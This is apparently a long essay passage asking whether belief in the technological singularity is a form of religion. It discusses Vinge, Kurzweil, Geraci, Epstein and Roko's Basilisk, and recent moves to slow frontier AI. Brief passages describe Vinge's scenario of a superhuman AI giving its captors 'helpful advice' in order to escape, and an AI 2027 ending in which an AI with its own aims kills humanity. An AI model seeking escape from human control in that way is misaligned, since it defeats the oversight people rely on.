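In 2012, Hughes wondered why, if Singularitarians really believed that a laboratory might soon destroy the world, so few of them did more than give a little money to research. He suggested that they were men who saw the computer as their tool of change, had not grown up with guns and rarely lived near one another. A less sociological explanation is that many of them thought violence was wrong and unlikely to work. Hughes expected attacks to come from other groups, and pointed to anarchists who had claimed responsibility for shooting a nuclear engineering executive in Italy and had cited Theodore Kaczynski, the American who mailed bombs to scientists, as an inspiration.

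### "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will"

Vinge argued that competition prevents anyone from refusing the singularity. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such an advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

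Fisher and Severini call this the strong version of the forecast, in which the transformation is bound to come. In the weak version, which they attribute to Bostrom, it is only likely, because present trends might not continue and superintelligence might be impossible. Kurzweil's case is stronger than Vinge's. He grants that every technology levels off, but says that a new one always takes over, and he traces this pattern back to the beginning of the universe. The American historian Henry Adams made a similar argument in the 1900s. He started with the rate at which coal output doubled, proposed a law of acceleration that governed even human thought, and calculated that the curve of progress would become vertical by 2025 at the latest.

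"Inevitable" can mean that an event will happen whatever people do, or that people will certainly act to bring it about. Marxists argued about the difference in the 1890s. The German jurist Rudolf Stammler asked why anyone would found a party to bring about a revolution that was certain to happen, when nobody founds one to bring about a lunar eclipse. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied that human action helps cause revolutions but not eclipses. The singularity would also result from human action, with engineers working on it, investors paying them and governments allowing it. Vinge was predicting that these people would not stop, and he could be wrong.

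His view has some historical support. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly built the largest programme in the world. On the other side, many countries forbid human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a baby, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018. But cloning a baby would bring much less of an advantage than building a superhuman engineer.

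In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller experiments continue, and as a trial the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

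A company had therefore voluntarily held back in the middle of a race, which someone who took Vinge literally would not expect. But the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Vinge's argument would lead one to expect such a small effect when only one company slows down.

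An agreement between governments might do more. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham wants people to stay in charge of superhuman machines and isn't proposing to forbid them. Vinge thought that keeping control was impractical too. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Sooner or later, he said, the prisoner would offer some "helpful advice" that also made it possible to escape.

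Religious believers have also disagreed about whether people can change the date. The Second Letter of Peter tells Christians to look forward to the day of God and hasten its coming, and a rabbi in the Talmud says that redemption would come at once if Israel kept two Sabbaths properly. In both cases, people can affect only when the event happens, not whether it does.

### A forecast that prevents itself

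Expecting an event can also change whether it happens. The sociologist Robert Merton's standard example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that expecting the technological singularity could instead prevent it. If enough people believe it is near, they may organise against it, and their resistance may redirect or stop the research. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", a break in society that people bring about because they expect a break in technology.

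Jedlička points to early signs of resistance, including hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which won rules on the use of AI. He admits today's protests are too small to halt anything. The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect either. But he thinks the people now losing work to machines are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also warns that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at and delay change for decades.

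He doesn't say how large a reaction must be to count as a social singularity, which makes his idea harder to test. The same expectation can also have the opposite effect. Fisher and Severini argue that when people believe AI will transform everything, they feel pressure to build it before their rivals do, so the forecast helps to fulfil itself. In the worst case Vinge described in 1998, two states are each convinced that the first to reach superhuman intelligence will win permanently. They spy on each other and take greater risks as the race nears its final hours. He thought this might be a real extinction event.

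Anthropic has long justified building powerful AI by arguing that the technology is coming regardless and that companies concerned with safety should be at the forefront. It has now slowed down because of what it expects to build.

Jonah's prophecy that Nineveh would be destroyed led its people to repent, and when God spared the city, Jonah was furious. Kokotajlo and Lifland want the AI companies to slow down, so they would presumably be pleased if their forecast failed because people heeded it.

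## The case that the singularity is religion all the same

Scholars who call the singularity religious mostly don't dispute that Vinge proposed a cause for it or that Lifland revises his dates when new measurements come in. They are more interested in what Moravec and Kurzweil hope for, where those hopes came from, and how people who share them live.

Someone who asks whether the singularity is a religion may be asking where the idea came from, what form it has, what it does for the people who believe it, or whether it is true. The answer to one of these questions seldom settles another. For example, Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion still hold, although he thought the planets' orbits expressed God's geometry, and a horoscope can comfort people even if it is false.

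### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Geraci makes the most detailed argument about form. He begins with ancient Jewish and Christian writings, including Paul's letters, Revelation, and 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, two Jewish books written in response to the Roman destruction of the Temple in AD 70. In these texts, human bodies are too tainted by sin to live in God's coming kingdom, so God will give glorious, angelic bodies to the saved.

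In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of the apocalyptic outlook: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live in it. In a 2010 book he added the dualism that he thinks causes the alienation. For ancient apocalyptic writers, that dualism was between good and evil.

Geraci finds all four in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In these books, the division is between mind and body. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and Moravec thought the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst thing about a person's death. The new world is cyberspace, where uploaded people will live as software, at first in robot bodies and later without any, and will even simulate the dead. Evolution,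 rather than God, guarantees that all this will happen.

Geraci admits that other writers on his list fit less well. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who has had electronics implanted in his arm, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies.

The comparison works only if human frailty is treated as equivalent to sin. 4 Ezra asks why God lets the wicked prosper, whereas Moravec complains about slow learning and poor memory. Both express dissatisfaction with the world and expect a better one, but the improvement sought in 4 Ezra is justice, while Moravec wants more capacity. Geraci's categories are broad enough to cover both, so they hide this large difference.

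Geraci drew his modern examples mainly from Moravec and Kurzweil, so his list fits them. Forecasts outside his main texts are a better test. The table applies the list to Kurzweil, Vinge's 1993 essay and *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the leading company slows down and people keep control of their machines. In the other, the race continues and an AI with its own aims kills humanity.

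| Geraci's feature | Vinge (1993) | Kurzweil (2005) | *AI 2027* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dualistic world | No | Largely: the mind is a pattern and the body holds it back | No |
| Alienation from the present | Hardly: Vinge is uneasy about losing the human era | Yes: slow brains, ageing and death | No: the writers want people to stay in charge |
| Transcendent new world | A new era, which may be terrible | Yes: the universe wakes up | Abundance in one ending, extinction in the other |
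| Purified bodies | Possible, for people who merge with machines | Yes: repaired bodies, then uploaded minds | No: the AI stores scans of its victims' brains |

Only Kurzweil has all four features. *AI 2027* is apocalyptic in the everyday sense, since everyone may die, but it values the present world and tries to save it. Geraci's argument therefore describes one branch of futurism very well, but it doesn't extend to everyone who expects superhuman machines, and it is a poor fit for the people who fear them most.

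### Kurzweil and three preachers

The theologian Ron Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil with three recent bestselling American evangelical writers instead of ancient texts. They were Hal Lindsey; Rick Warren, whose *The Purpose Driven Life* (2002) has sold more than 30 million copies; and Rob Bell, who upset many evangelicals with *Love Wins* (2011) by doubting that God would send billions of people to hell. Cole-Turner asked how different each man expects the future to be, what will cause the change, and whether it will come in stages.

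Lindsey's and Kurzweil's predictions are surprisingly similar. Both expect enormous changes within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. Lindsey suggested that the generation had begun with the founding of Israel in 1948 and would last about forty years. Both also expect a transformation of matter itself. Kurzweil discusses John Smart's speculation about "transcension", in which a civilisation that has filled its own region of space with intelligence makes a new universe and leaves for it. This idea reminded Cole-Turner of the rapture.

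Warren is much less like Kurzweil. He thinks Jesus told his followers that the timing of his return was none of their business. He describes life on earth as a test and a rehearsal for eternity, in which God gradually improves people's characters. Kurzweil expects people to acquire powers that religions ascribe to God, whereas Warren says God never makes anyone divine and calls the hope of becoming a god Satan's oldest temptation.

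Bell is closer to Kurzweil, because he believes that heaven is this world renewed and that God wants human partners in renewing it. Cole-Turner also notices that Kurzweil shares Bell's and Warren's confidence that everything will end well. Vinge's future, in which superhuman powers may or may not be kind, reminds Cole-Turner more of Lindsey's.

Cole-Turner finds the main difference in the roles of God and human effort. The preachers' God exists from the beginning and directs the world towards its end, while Kurzweil's appears only at the end, as a product of the process. In Lindsey's scheme, people can do almost nothing to change events, and technology mostly makes human evil more destructive, whereas in Kurzweil's, inventors start the transformation. Cole-Turner warns against exaggerating this contrast, because once machines exceed human intelligence, humans no longer direct events in Kurzweil's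 account either.

The three preachers disagree widely about when the end will come, where heaven is and who will get there. On some points, Kurzweil is closer to one of them than they are to each other. A critic who says that the singularity resembles Christianity therefore has to specify which version of Christianity they mean.

### How much a resemblance proves

A cruder version of the comparison appeared on 20 May 2011, the day before Harold Camping's predicted rapture. *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, published in First Things, lists resemblances between the two. For example, both events happen at a specific moment, and belief in either is faith as the Letter to the Hebrews defines it, "the evidence of things not seen". But next year's solar eclipse will also happen at a specific moment and has not yet been seen, so these two resemblances don't show that belief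 in the singularity is religious.

Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) compares fears of AI with earlier predictions of doom. In the scenario it describes, people build a machine cleverer than themselves, which outwits them, gains enormous power and destroys them. The comparison with failed prophecies is reasonable as a warning. But climate change and nuclear war are real dangers, and people can tell them as the same kind of story. The climate story has a greedy civilisation, scientists whom nobody heeds, a deadline, a call to give up comforts, and a restored earth for those who listen. The nuclear story has fire from the sky and a handful of survivors.

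So a prediction can easily resemble religious eschatology when the list of shared features is short and vague. Geraci's list is harder to match because it includes new bodies, which climate scientists don't promise. Kurzweil promises both a new world and purified bodies, so coincidence is a less convincing explanation, and it is reasonable to ask whether he inherited the combination from religion.

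A forecast's form can also affect how strongly its popularity counts as evidence that it is true. Suppose that 80% of true forecasts become popular, compared with 10% of dull false ones and 60% of false ones with an exciting apocalyptic plot. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their exact values. If a dull forecast becomes popular, the odds that it is true rise eightfold. If an apocalyptic one does, they rise by only a third. An attractive story therefore makes popularity very weak evidence for a forecast, but it doesn't make popularity evidence against the forecast or weaken any other evidence.

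### Where the idea came from

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that technology and religion "have evolved together", as quoted on *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, and that religious belief still pervades engineering. In his chapter on AI, he found that many researchers were fascinated by a disembodied, godlike intelligence and saw it as a step towards personal immortality. He traced this fascination from George Boole, the Victorian mathematician whose algebra computers use, to Moravec.

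In 1998, Brin treated technology as a fourth route to a higher state, after prayer, moral behaviour and mental discipline, and called it "techno-transcendentalism". On this view, engineers and monks may want the same thing without either having learned it from the other. If Brin is right, the parallels are real but have little to do with Christianity in particular.

Geraci answers that engineers in a different religious culture want something different, and he uses Japan as evidence. In Shinto, the country's indigenous religion, sacred power, or *kami*, exists in trees and rivers and also in manufactured things. When industrial robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests sometimes performed a ceremony and workers brought flowers. In 1928 the biologist Makoto Nishimura exhibited a golden automaton at celebrations for Emperor Hirohito's accession, and some visitors prayed to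 it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots, like everything else, have the Buddha-nature, or potential for awakening, but he doubted that anyone could be sure a robot would ever be conscious.

In these examples, robots have a place in religious life without anyone hoping to escape from the body, which suggests that building robots doesn't automatically lead people to hope for uploading. But Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, so comparing them can't isolate one cause. Geraci himself says that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity. He has since added India to the comparison in a later book. ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an extract from that book, repeats his claim that technological salvation has Christian roots.

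Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, rejected the choice between science and religion in a 2024 article in the journal *Religion*. He points out that many believers in progress never made that choice, although debates about whether futurists are religious or secular usually assume that a religious past gave way to a secular present. Joseph Priestley, the eighteenth-century minister and chemist who isolated oxygen, thought that God had planned human improvement and that scientists were carrying out the plan.

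Krüger thinks the people who insist on a clean boundary between the singularity and religion depend on one another. Bostrom avoids the word "singularity" because of its almost millenarian associations, while the theologian Oliver Dürr calls the transhumanists' hope a "pseudo-eschatology". Bostrom is protecting the purity of science and Dürr that of Christianity, and each defines his own side against the other. Tipler, Kurzweil and the Mormon transhumanists fall between them. Krüger borrows the term "multiple temporalities" to describe how several ways of ordering the past and future coexist and develop in reaction to each other.

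His description of the quarrel is persuasive, and it explains why the quarrel never ends. He is less careful about where the idea of the singularity came from. He observes that Kurzweil's epochs run from matter to life to mind, as Teilhard's stages do, and that Kurzweil doesn't say where he got them. But matter, life and mind did appear in that order, so any history of the universe will put them in that order. Blumenberg's objection to Löwith applies here too. Kurzweil's ending, in which the universe wakes up, is better evidence of a religious source, since nothing in the history of matter requires it.

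Proof that the forecast has religious roots would not settle whether it is true. Charles Stross traced transhumanism to Nikolai Fyodorov, and readers discussed his argument in LessWrong's *[LINK] Charlie Stross*. The commenter Normal_Anomaly replied that these roots matter only if modern transhumanists share some of Fyodorov's mistaken beliefs. Another commenter, JoshuaZ, had less sympathy for transhumanism but still thought Stross was arguing from guilt by association.

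An idea's religious ancestry doesn't make it false, but it can help a critic find mistakes, because people sometimes keep a conclusion after giving up the belief that supported it. For example, a Christian who expects to meet the dead again relies on a God who can raise them, so anyone who keeps that expectation without the God needs another reason for it.

### What believers do

Geraci also looked for the ideas among working roboticists. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Older faculty remembered Moravec, and many had read *Mind Children*. Quite a few graduate students knew the same promises from science fiction. Geraci calls the apocalyptic imagination low-profile but widespread. A less generous reading is that most people at the institute rarely thought about immortality.

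Geraci's survey of robot hobbyists found that 30% had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. He recruited people partly through a robotics website, so those interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer, and someone who has read Kurzweil doesn't necessarily believe him. Geraci himself says that robotics research doesn't depend on any of these promises.

He found more influence in government and business. William Sims Bainbridge, who managed research programmes at the National Science Foundation, was a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group whose aims included mind uploading. Kurzweil testified to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology programme, which Congress approved in 2003. About 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in Singularity University's first graduate course. A visiting *Popular Science* reporter found the students "stunningly sane".

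Whether belief in the singularity counts as religion depends on how religion is defined. Some scholars define it by its content, usually gods or spirits, and others by what it does, such as giving people a purpose and a community. Geraci follows the second approach, using the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanists do this constantly, though the definition is broad enough to include many novelists and zoologists too. Chidester uses the phrase "authentic fake" for invented movements that still serve a real religious function for their members, and Geraci thinks it fits the transhumanists. Kelsen would have rejected Chidester's definition because it doesn't require a god.

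In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, looks for religious behaviour that would count under either definition. He starts with Levandowski's Way of the Future, which registered with the tax authorities as a church. Levandowski argued that something a billion times smarter than the smartest human could only be called a god. When he closed the church, he gave its remaining money, a little over $172,000, to a civil rights fund. When he reopened it, he claimed that a couple of thousand people were joining him.

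Epstein considers Roko's Basilisk a more influential example. A user called Roko posted this thought experiment on LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better. In Epstein's version, a future superintelligence tries to do as much good as possible, and it could do more if it existed sooner. To encourage people to build it quickly, it will punish anyone who knew it might exist and failed to help, so only people who have heard the argument are in danger. Yudkowsky, who ran the site, banned discussion of it.

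The Basilisk plainly resembles hell. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied it as an example of implicit religion, the religious patterns in lives that people consider secular. She finds a tension in communities that set reason against religion and look down on believers in God, yet return to religious stories. But Epstein goes too far in describing the Basilisk's audience as a community of belief. Yudkowsky has said he never thought a friendly AI would behave this way, and most readers treated the argument as a puzzle or a joke. A few were frightened, and their fear is better evidence of religious feeling than the Basilisk's plot.

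A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked its members to message friends or strangers about the singularity on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier. The group said that greater awareness would make the singularity happen sooner. Since 2011, rationalists, many of whom worry about AI, have also gathered for a winter "Secular Solstice", with songs and a period of darkness. Its organisers deliberately borrowed from religious services because they wanted the fellowship, which people can get from a ceremony without believing anything supernatural.

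Lincoln Cannon, the Mormon transhumanist, is open about the religious connection. He told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity are, in his mind, "the same thing". Krüger's argument fits him exactly, because he doesn't accept that he has to choose between the two. Cannon also runs a company that sells health supplements, and when he spoke to Epstein he was 48, the age at which his father had died of cancer.

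In *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* (2011), the pseudonymous enthusiast Singularity Utopia called the singularity "the opposite of religion" because it requires confidence in human skill instead of supernatural powers. That is a fair answer about the cause of the event, but it doesn't show what the belief does for the believer, since people can take comfort in either.

Many critics think people believe in the singularity because it comforts them. Epstein argues that people who fear death tell themselves stories large enough to make it seem escapable. In a 2012 essay, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot drew on terror management theory, a psychological theory that people cling to their beliefs to control their fear of dying. The theory is shaky. In 2022 a group of 21 laboratories reported that they had tried to reproduce one of its main results and found no effect. Armstrong and Sotala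 had also found no tendency among forecasters to predict that human-level AI would arrive just before their own deaths. Proudfoot added that explaining a belief by the fear of death doesn't refute it, whether the belief is in the singularity or in the claims of religion.

The idea that people believe in the singularity because it comforts them also fits badly with those who expect AI to kill everyone. The science writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, argues that they and the optimists share a fantasy about all-powerful machines, and that both groups serve the same interests. AI companies may well profit from talk of terrifying power, but Yudkowsky wants governments to stop them from building superintelligence, and that would hurt their business. The National Catholic Reporter finds Silicon Valley's language about AI increasingly religious, but this is weak evidence that the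 singularity is a religion, since people also use religious words for secular things, such as when they call guitarists gods.

### Whether belief in it rests on faith

The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord has charged that belief in the singularity does not rest on evidence. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) starts from propositions that are "weighty and unseen", meaning that they are about something momentous that nobody can yet observe, such as the resurrection of the dead or the arrival of the singularity within a century. The paper considers three views of when someone ought to believe such a proposition. A rationalist requires a proof or a strong deductive argument. An empiricist, in the paper's sense, requires direct perception of the thing itself. A fideist thinks people should believe without evidence, or even against it.

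They then argue that nobody has a sound proof of the singularity and nobody has perceived it, so its believers must be fideists. Some Christians have defended fideism, most famously Søren Kierkegaard, but Descartes and Leibniz thought it irrational. Bringsjord and his son Alexander conclude that belief in the singularity is a religious view "of the lowest order", and that scientists shouldn't take it seriously.

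The argument fails because the three options leave out most of what people know about the future. An epidemiologist who expects a disease to spread has no proof and hasn't seen next month's patients. She reasons from past cases and from how infection works, yet the Bringsjords' standard would make her a fideist. Vinge replied to a longer 2012 version of the argument, co-written with Paul Bello. He said that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics, and repeated his advice to compare scenarios and watch for symptoms. He didn't mind if some of the people involved were a little fideistic, because entrepreneurs who demanded good evidence before starting would fail less often but also invent less.

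The 2012 version also disputes the premise that AI will reach human level, arguing that human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer. They might, for example, equal an imaginary machine that can finish infinitely many steps and then continue, in which case ordinary computers could never match them. Michael Anissimov, a supporter of the singularity, answered that nothing in cognitive science suggests that brains work like this. The example shows that the premise isn't certain, but few of its defenders had claimed it was.

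Another commenter in the same LessWrong thread pointed out that the paper tries to debunk arguments for the singularity, but someone who offers arguments, even bad ones, isn't relying on faith alone.

One piece of the Bringsjords' evidence now supports the opposite view. In 2011 they wrote that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to converse in natural language, and they counted this as a perceived fact against the singularity. By 2025 GPT-4.5 was beating people in five-minute Turing tests. Other confident doubts from the period have held up no better. According to Geraci, nearly all the contributors to a 2008 special issue of the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* thought that a computer equal to the human brain was centuries away. This doesn't prove that a singularity is coming, but it is the kind of evidence that critics say believers lack when they accuse them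 of fideism.

### Whether the copy would be the same person

Proudfoot made a narrower argument, about the belief that people will live for ever as software. She called this belief "technological supernaturalism" and pointed out that its language can closely resemble older religious language. For example, Kurzweil compared the singularity to the sun, which is hard to look at directly. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury wrote that the light in which God lives was too bright for the eye of his soul.

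Proudfoot's main objection is about identity. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a pattern, so an exact copy of the pattern is that person. Suppose a machine scans Ann, destroys her body and makes two perfect copies. If each copy is Ann, the copies must be the same person as each other. But they are two people, so they can't both be Ann, and since neither has a better claim than the other, neither is Ann. Now suppose the machine makes only one copy. That copy is exactly as it would have been if the other existed, so Proudfoot concludes that it isn't Ann either.

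One response, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is to stop requiring identity. If someone continues Ann's memories, character and plans, that may be about as good as ordinary survival, even if that person isn't strictly Ann. A person could reasonably accept this, but it is less than the promise of living for ever. Proudfoot's distinctions might interest someone about to step into the scanner, but the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who agreed with her about the religious parallels, called them nitpicking and of little interest to scientists.

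Defenders of the singularity often answer the charge that it is religion by pointing to a physical mechanism, and they have one for superhuman machines. Good's loop consists of engineers, chips and programs, and people can measure whether it is speeding up. Uploading has at least the outline of a mechanism, since someone might one day record a brain in enough detail to simulate it. But no measurement of the simulation could settle Proudfoot's question, because a perfect copy would behave exactly as a survivor would. Even if a machine could one day use Kurzweil's boxes of letters to imitate his father so well that he couldn't tell the difference, he would still have to take it on trust that his father had come back.
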